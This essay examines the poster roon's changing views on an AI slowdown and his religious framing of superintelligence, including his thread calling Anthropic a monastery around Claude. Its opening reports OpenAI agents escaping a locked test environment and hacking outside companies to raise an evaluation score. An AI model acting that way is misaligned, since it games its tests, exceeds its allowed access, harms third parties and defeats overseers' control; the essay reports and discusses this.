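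On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said that the company had paused its model training and that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On a Saturday soon afterwards, probably the 25th, roon posted that if the world could coordinate "a global capabilities slowdown today" he "would likely press that magic button". Hashim quotes the post in *The AI slowdown is coming*.

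On 28 July roon's name appeared on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. roon said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had decided "it's cooler if I'm roon".

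The button post is better evidence of a change of mind than the signature. People could sign without wanting to slow anything yet. Mowshowitz records in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, a signatory from OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still "much faster than even today's rate". OpenAI endorsed the letter, so roon wasn't defying his employer by signing, though by one count on the day of publication, only 350 of its roughly 10,500 employees had signed.

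In April, roon thought a pause would achieve nothing, but by late July he would probably have chosen a slowdown. His view on whether a slowdown is possible changed less, since he wrote about a magic button, which by definition nobody has. The hack could count as the "massively bad event" of his 2024 exception. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the hack in a comment that akrolsmir (2026) preserved in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories. But roon doesn't mention the hack in either his sentence about the button or his remark about the signature, and the timing alone doesn't establish that it changed his mind.

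His "if" still matters a lot to someone working at a frontier lab. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that summer that it was no longer rational for anyone there to do capabilities research, with or without an agreement, because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to do the same. On Irving's view, roon has a small button of his own, since he could stop too. Mowshowitz didn't go that far, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

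In August roon sounded more worried himself. He wrote that it was "pretty weird" to be alive for the planet's only machine intelligence singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. He was sympathetic to anthropic arguments, which draw conclusions from when and where we exist, and thought the situation "bodes poorly in some ways". He didn't spell out the argument. In a common version, if trillions of people were going to live after the singularity, we should expect to be among them, so our living through it suggests that few will follow. Philosophers dispute whether it is valid to reason as though we had been drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. Mowshowitz agreed that the situation bodes poorly and told roon to approach it as he otherwise would.

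## Why he describes superintelligence in religious terms

roon writes about AI in terms of gods, priests and monasteries, although he claims no creed. When Liron Shapira asked him in 2024 whether he belonged to any religions, philosophies or movements, he answered "Not super". He uses the vocabulary in three ways, and they commit him to very different things.

Sometimes roon uses gods only as a metaphor for great power. He wanted to chronicle the AI industry, and in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution he complained that its "titanic scale" had lacked "the right kind of metaphor". He mostly meant "dance of the gods", his phrase from the 2024 exchange in which Leahy accused him of submission, in this metaphorical sense.

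At other times roon uses religious terms to describe how people behave around AI. On 4 May 2026, according to *@tszzl (roon)*, he wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-4o had mixed highbrow and lowbrow well enough to create "a popular religion". He had some grounds for this, since users protested so loudly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 that the company brought it back within days.

He also uses religious language to make a claim about where history is going. On 18 April 2026 he wrote that nuclear weapons had led to "unprecedented global peace" and that Oppenheimer "was listening to god". Six days later he called technology "the fundamental arrow of history". This is close to a belief in providence, because it implies that building powerful things tends to turn out well even when the builders can't see how. Eighty years without a nuclear war are some evidence for that, but a single nuclear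 war could overturn it.

### Eight futures and a crib

His essay "AGI Futures" (2023) mostly uses gods and monsters as metaphors for power. Infinite Loops lists eight scenarios in the notes to his interview: Neuralink Third Impact, Simulation Theory, Dumb Matter, Balrog Awakened, Ultra Kessler Syndrome, The Tragedy of Taiwan, For Dust Thou Art, and CEV Super Intelligence. Only "For Dust Thou Art" comes from scripture, where it is part of God's judgment on Adam in Genesis. The Third Impact comes from an anime series in which human minds dissolve into one. The Balrog is a demon that Tolkien's dwarves wake by mining too deep, and Kessler syndrome is a chain of collisions that fills the space around Earth with debris.

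Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, a man who wants a diamond picks box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. The AI would reason this way about everyone, act where people's informed wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict.

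*time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with giving an AI a fixed set of goals. Yudkowsky's paper shows why someone might not want to fix an AI's goals. He wrote at the top that the paper should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

roon's objection was that even a perfect guardian could make life "an endless crib for an infinite baby". That is an image, but one can turn it into an argument:

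1. A guardian that perfectly served humanity's considered wishes would prevent all serious harm.
2. If nobody can come to serious harm, nothing real is at stake in what people do.
3. A life without real stakes lacks meaning.

So life under a perfect guardian would lack meaning.

If "stakes" means danger, the third premise is false. A woman who raises a daughter near a good hospital faces less danger than her great-grandmother, who buried three children, but nobody thinks motherhood means less to her. The premise is much more plausible if "stakes" means that something depends on what a person does, but then the second premise fails, because a great deal still depends on the mother. Her daughter may grow up kind or cruel, and may or may not want to speak to her in twenty years. A guardian could guarantee a good result only by managing the daughter as well.

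*varieties of doom* discusses a guardian that goes even further. CelestAI, an AI from a work of fan fiction, surrounds people with invented companions, plays all of them itself, and counts on people to become absorbed in their new social circle and forget this. In such a world the mother's efforts would make no difference to any real daughter, though she would still believe they did. roon's objection is convincing against a guardian like this one, but much less convincing against one that cures leukaemia and otherwise leaves families alone.

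Yudkowsky could also have answered the first premise. If people would hate the crib on reflection, a machine that does what they would want on reflection won't build it. One of his stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny.

The word "baby" hints at a better objection, which is that even a safe machine would do people's growing up for them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine works out what people would want if they had grown up further. Suppose parents could correctly predict whom their sixteen-year-old daughter would choose to marry at thirty, and arranged the match now. She would get the right husband but miss the fourteen years in which she would have come to choose him. People under a CEV guardian could likewise live by moral conclusions they had not reached themselves. Yudkowsky could again answer that we might wish to do our own growing up, in which case a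 good guardian would mostly have to wait.

### Awe and physics

In "Eclipse", an essay from April 2024, when a total solar eclipse crossed North America, roon set a limit on his own mysticism. In a passage that *roon (@tszzl)* quotes, he wrote that "all metaphysics must incorporate physics" and that most human delusions are "less beautiful and less true than the iron law of the mathematical universe". People once took eclipses for messages from the gods, and crowds still gasp at them even though astronomers can now predict them to the second.

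This suggests that his gods aren't supernatural, and that he sees no conflict between knowing how a thing works and being in awe of it. The essay is another of his metaphors for power. But awe at a machine that gives advice is riskier than awe at an eclipse, because people ask the machine for its opinion on decisions such as whether to get divorced.

### The monastery

In "AGI Futures" roon compared the language models of the day to "a person whose ocular cortex has grown wildly out of proportion". By 2026 he was using religious language for a model that anyone could subscribe to. On 3 May he posted a long description of Anthropic and its model Claude. Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* reproduces the post with many of the replies.

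roon called it "a literal and useful description" that Anthropic "loves and worships claude" and lets Claude run a significant part of it. He said that the same was partly true of other labs, including OpenAI. Anthropic was a monastery, "a commercial-religious institution calculating the nine billion names of Claude". The allusion is to a story by Arthur C. Clarke in which monks use a computer to list all the names of God, and the stars go out when it finishes.

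He guessed that Claude would come to screen job applicants for cultural fit and help write performance reviews, and so "begin to select and shape the people around it". He also cited Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, because it allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector and refuse requests even from Anthropic.

GPT, by contrast, was a tool that people appreciate like a handaxe or a Porsche. A friend had told him that she saves her less dignified questions for GPT and keeps them from Claude. His explanation was that GPT is not an "Other", so nobody feels judged by it. (Two months later he predicted that tools would lose to systems that see themselves as moral agents, so by his own reckoning GPT can't stay a handaxe for long.)

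In all this, roon was partly describing how people behave and partly forecasting. In case he had been "too subtle", he added that the post was cautionary, that there was danger in "the single point of failure", and that he wanted "the human pantheon rather than machine god".

The failure could begin with Anthropic training Claude in a certain view of what is good. Claude would then help to hire Anthropic's staff and favour people who share that view, and those people would train the next Claude. If the first model slightly overrates tact, it would mark down the blunt applicant who would have told the company that its model flatters people. After several rounds of hiring, nobody left at the company would notice the fault. Unlike a bad priest's errors, which mislead only his own parish, this fault would meanwhile affect everyone who asks Claude whether to report a colleague or leave a husband.

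roon's worry doesn't depend on Claude being wrong, however. He wrote that everyone craves the guidance of "a moral superior, the whispering earring". The earring comes from a short story by Scott Alexander. It gives its wearers advice that is always right, and they lead happy and successful lives, but after they die it turns out that the parts of their brains that make decisions have withered away. This is the crib again, in a form that people put on voluntarily.

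Five days after the thread, he called it "intolerable" for any group to control "the meta ethical properties of superintelligence", meaning roughly its conception of what goodness is. On 10 May he wrote "death to the priesthood and death to the false gods".

### What he conceded

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, replied that roon's examples weren't evidence of worship. She thought they reflected a concern that a model's traits generalise in humanlike ways, and that training it to see itself as a mere tool could have bad effects. roon agreed "100%" and said he had "quite a low bar" for what counts as worship. Mowshowitz says roon thinks parents obviously worship their children in this sense.

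By that low standard, the charge is probably true but fairly harmless. Parents adore a toddler without deferring to the child's judgment, and the loop roon fears requires people to defer to Claude as well as love it.

Another Anthropic employee, Jeremy, denied that they do. He wrote that Claude does not run the company and that nobody there treats it as the supreme moral authority. He said he grew up in a "culty environment" and almost never notices signs of one at work. He added that monasteries "don't staff a department to catch god lying". He also defended the conscientious-objector clause, arguing that Anthropic explains its principles so that Claude can use judgement where rules fail, and that an agent that can reason about morality must be able to object. That seems right as far as it goes, since being allowed to refuse an instruction doesn't put Claude in charge.

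roon thanked Jeremy and admitted to "some poetic/rhetorical flourishes", which takes back much of the word "literal". But he kept the part that matters most to his argument. "I think you are setting up claude to be an ultimate arbiter of good", he wrote, though he called even this "a valid design choice". Jeremy's evidence was about how staff treat Claude now, whereas roon was talking about what they are building, so Jeremy could be right about the office without having answered him.

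Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found roon's post "fairly accurate" and called the way Anthropic relates to Claude "pretty scary". Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies the personalities of language models, complained that Anthropic didn't love and worship Claude enough and didn't have Claude's allegiance. roon answered that Claude "wouldn't be worthy of worship if they had its whole allegiance".

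That answer makes it harder to dismiss the reader who told roon that he had been "one shot by their marketing". roon replied that the post was "cautionary" and "not marketing". He surely meant it as a warning, but it also showed a rival's employee in awe of the company's product, which is publicity few companies could buy. The post also advertised GPT as a discreet place to take embarrassing questions. Sasha Gusev objected, based on his own experiment, that GPT has clear and reproducible preferences but obscures them better. If he is right, roon's friend is still subject to a machine's opinions, even though she doesn't hear them.

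A commenter on Mowshowitz's post brought up Isaiah's carpenter, who carves an idol from a tree and then prays to it. The commenter suggested that people have to forget their own work and skill to worship what they have made. That must be difficult for Anthropic's engineers, who spend their days correcting Claude's faults.

### The scholars' visits

Later that year Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times reported that Anthropic had been holding confidential meetings with dozens of religious scholars. She interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved and Christopher Olah, the co-founder who led the effort. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted her article as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

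Some of it supports roon. At a dinner in April, the month before roon's thread, Rabbi Mois Navon noticed that Olah and his colleagues were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". Navon, a former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of conscious machines, came to think they gave Claude a moral status equal to a person's. Some participants thought Anthropic seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. At least a few of the visitors came away persuaded that AI could be conscious.

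But a being can have rights without having authority, as children do. And a company that already took Claude as its god and highest moral authority would have little reason to fly in rabbis, Sikhs and evangelicals to ask how to make it good. Olah worried about what AI could do and hoped to make the world safer by getting the models to choose goodness.

The meetings are more directly relevant to the single point of failure. Anthropic drew on many moral traditions, but it alone decided what to take from them and put the result into one family of models. It also required many of the scholars to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, so outsiders will find it hard to learn whose advice it took. The meetings are therefore evidence for roon's worry about control, even though they count against the picture of monks bowing to Claude.

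### Technopoly

The day after the thread, roon wrote that the media and education critic Neil Postman was "basically right", and that it is therefore "not much of an escalation to worship language models". In his 1992 book *Technopoly*, Postman used the title word for a culture that looks to technology for its authority and purposes, whereas earlier cultures used tools to serve beliefs they got elsewhere. A person in a technopoly might feel rested until they read on their watch that they slept badly. On 5 May, roon added that many people worship algorithms "less beneficent than Claude".

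In the thread he said that Claude's influence was "a stage beyond even classic technopoly", which sounds like more of an escalation and seems closer to the truth. The man with the watch gets a number and has to decide what to do about it, while Claude can tell him what to do, give reasons and answer his objections.

Also on 5 May, roon responded to the claim that "technology is just very clearly making us less happy" by calling it "a very reasonable line of inquiry", though he offered no data or answer. The question complicates his view that technology gives history its direction, because if technology also makes people less happy, history may be heading somewhere they don't want to go. The next day he wrote that everyone was in thrall to "technocapital optimization ghosts", and that this was "good for acceleration and bad for you". Technocapital is the philosopher Nick Land's term for technology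 and capital as a single process that drives itself. Less than three weeks earlier, in April, roon had written of hearing god in the march of technology.

### How many gods

roon's alternative to the machine god is a pantheon of superintelligent entities with "non trivial differences in their souls". The opposite of a pantheon is a singleton, a single agent or system with decisive power over the world.

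A pantheon might come about without anyone planning it. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that self-improving AI would produce a new ecosystem under "the law of the jungle", with no single ruler. roon likewise expects intelligence to spread among competing firms. But an ecosystem can be diverse without guaranteeing a place for any of its members, so having many systems won't by itself make a pantheon "human".

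StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, a machine-made summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher davidad, reports his view that a coalition of 5 to 31 aligned AI centres of power could defend against rogue AI better than any single unaligned superintelligence could attack. He wants them to differ in their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and system prompts (its standing instructions). His figure is about defence against rogue AI, but roon wants protection against moral error. That protection depends more on whether the systems make different mistakes than on how many there are.

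On 9 May roon called it "actually worrying" that the models had apparently come to think alike about everything that matters. Some agreement is good, since nobody should want a god that favours slavery, but it is good evidence only when the systems reached it separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five systems has a 10% chance of getting some grave moral question wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is under 1%. If they all learned the same error from the same texts, that chance is still 10%, and their agreement makes people more confident in the error. The day before, roon had joked that "lesswrong runs the world", meaning the forum whose writing he suspects Anthropic of using in training.

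A few companies currently give these systems their characters, so the pantheon would replace one priesthood with several. Universal basic compute would give everyone time with the gods but no say in what they are like. Building obedient tools instead doesn't help much either. If a model refuses only what company policy forbids, whoever writes the policy decides what is good, and the model will do anything else its user wants.

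The gods might also fight each other. Nathan Labenz named competition between AI systems as one reason for roon's optimism in 2024. Competition among bakeries keeps bread cheap partly because the law stops them from attacking each other. A power that could keep the peace among superintelligent systems would have to be stronger than they are, so it would start to resemble the singleton. States have partly solved a similar problem with churches by keeping force for themselves and leaving worship to believers. An arbiter that only prevented attacks would leave room for a pantheon, as long as something stopped it from adopting its own view of the good life.

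Five guardians wouldn't necessarily leave people more to do than one. If all five cure every disease and settle every quarrel, people are still looked after like infants and only get to choose by whom. They gain something when the guardians disagree. For example, a woman might ask two systems whether to move her mother into a care home. If one recommends doing it now and the other recommends waiting, she has to think about what she owes her mother, which she might never have done if she had asked only one.

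She could also follow whichever system gives the answer that suits her, which would give systems that compete for followers a reason to be lenient. roon's friend already takes her embarrassing questions to the system she doesn't expect to judge her.
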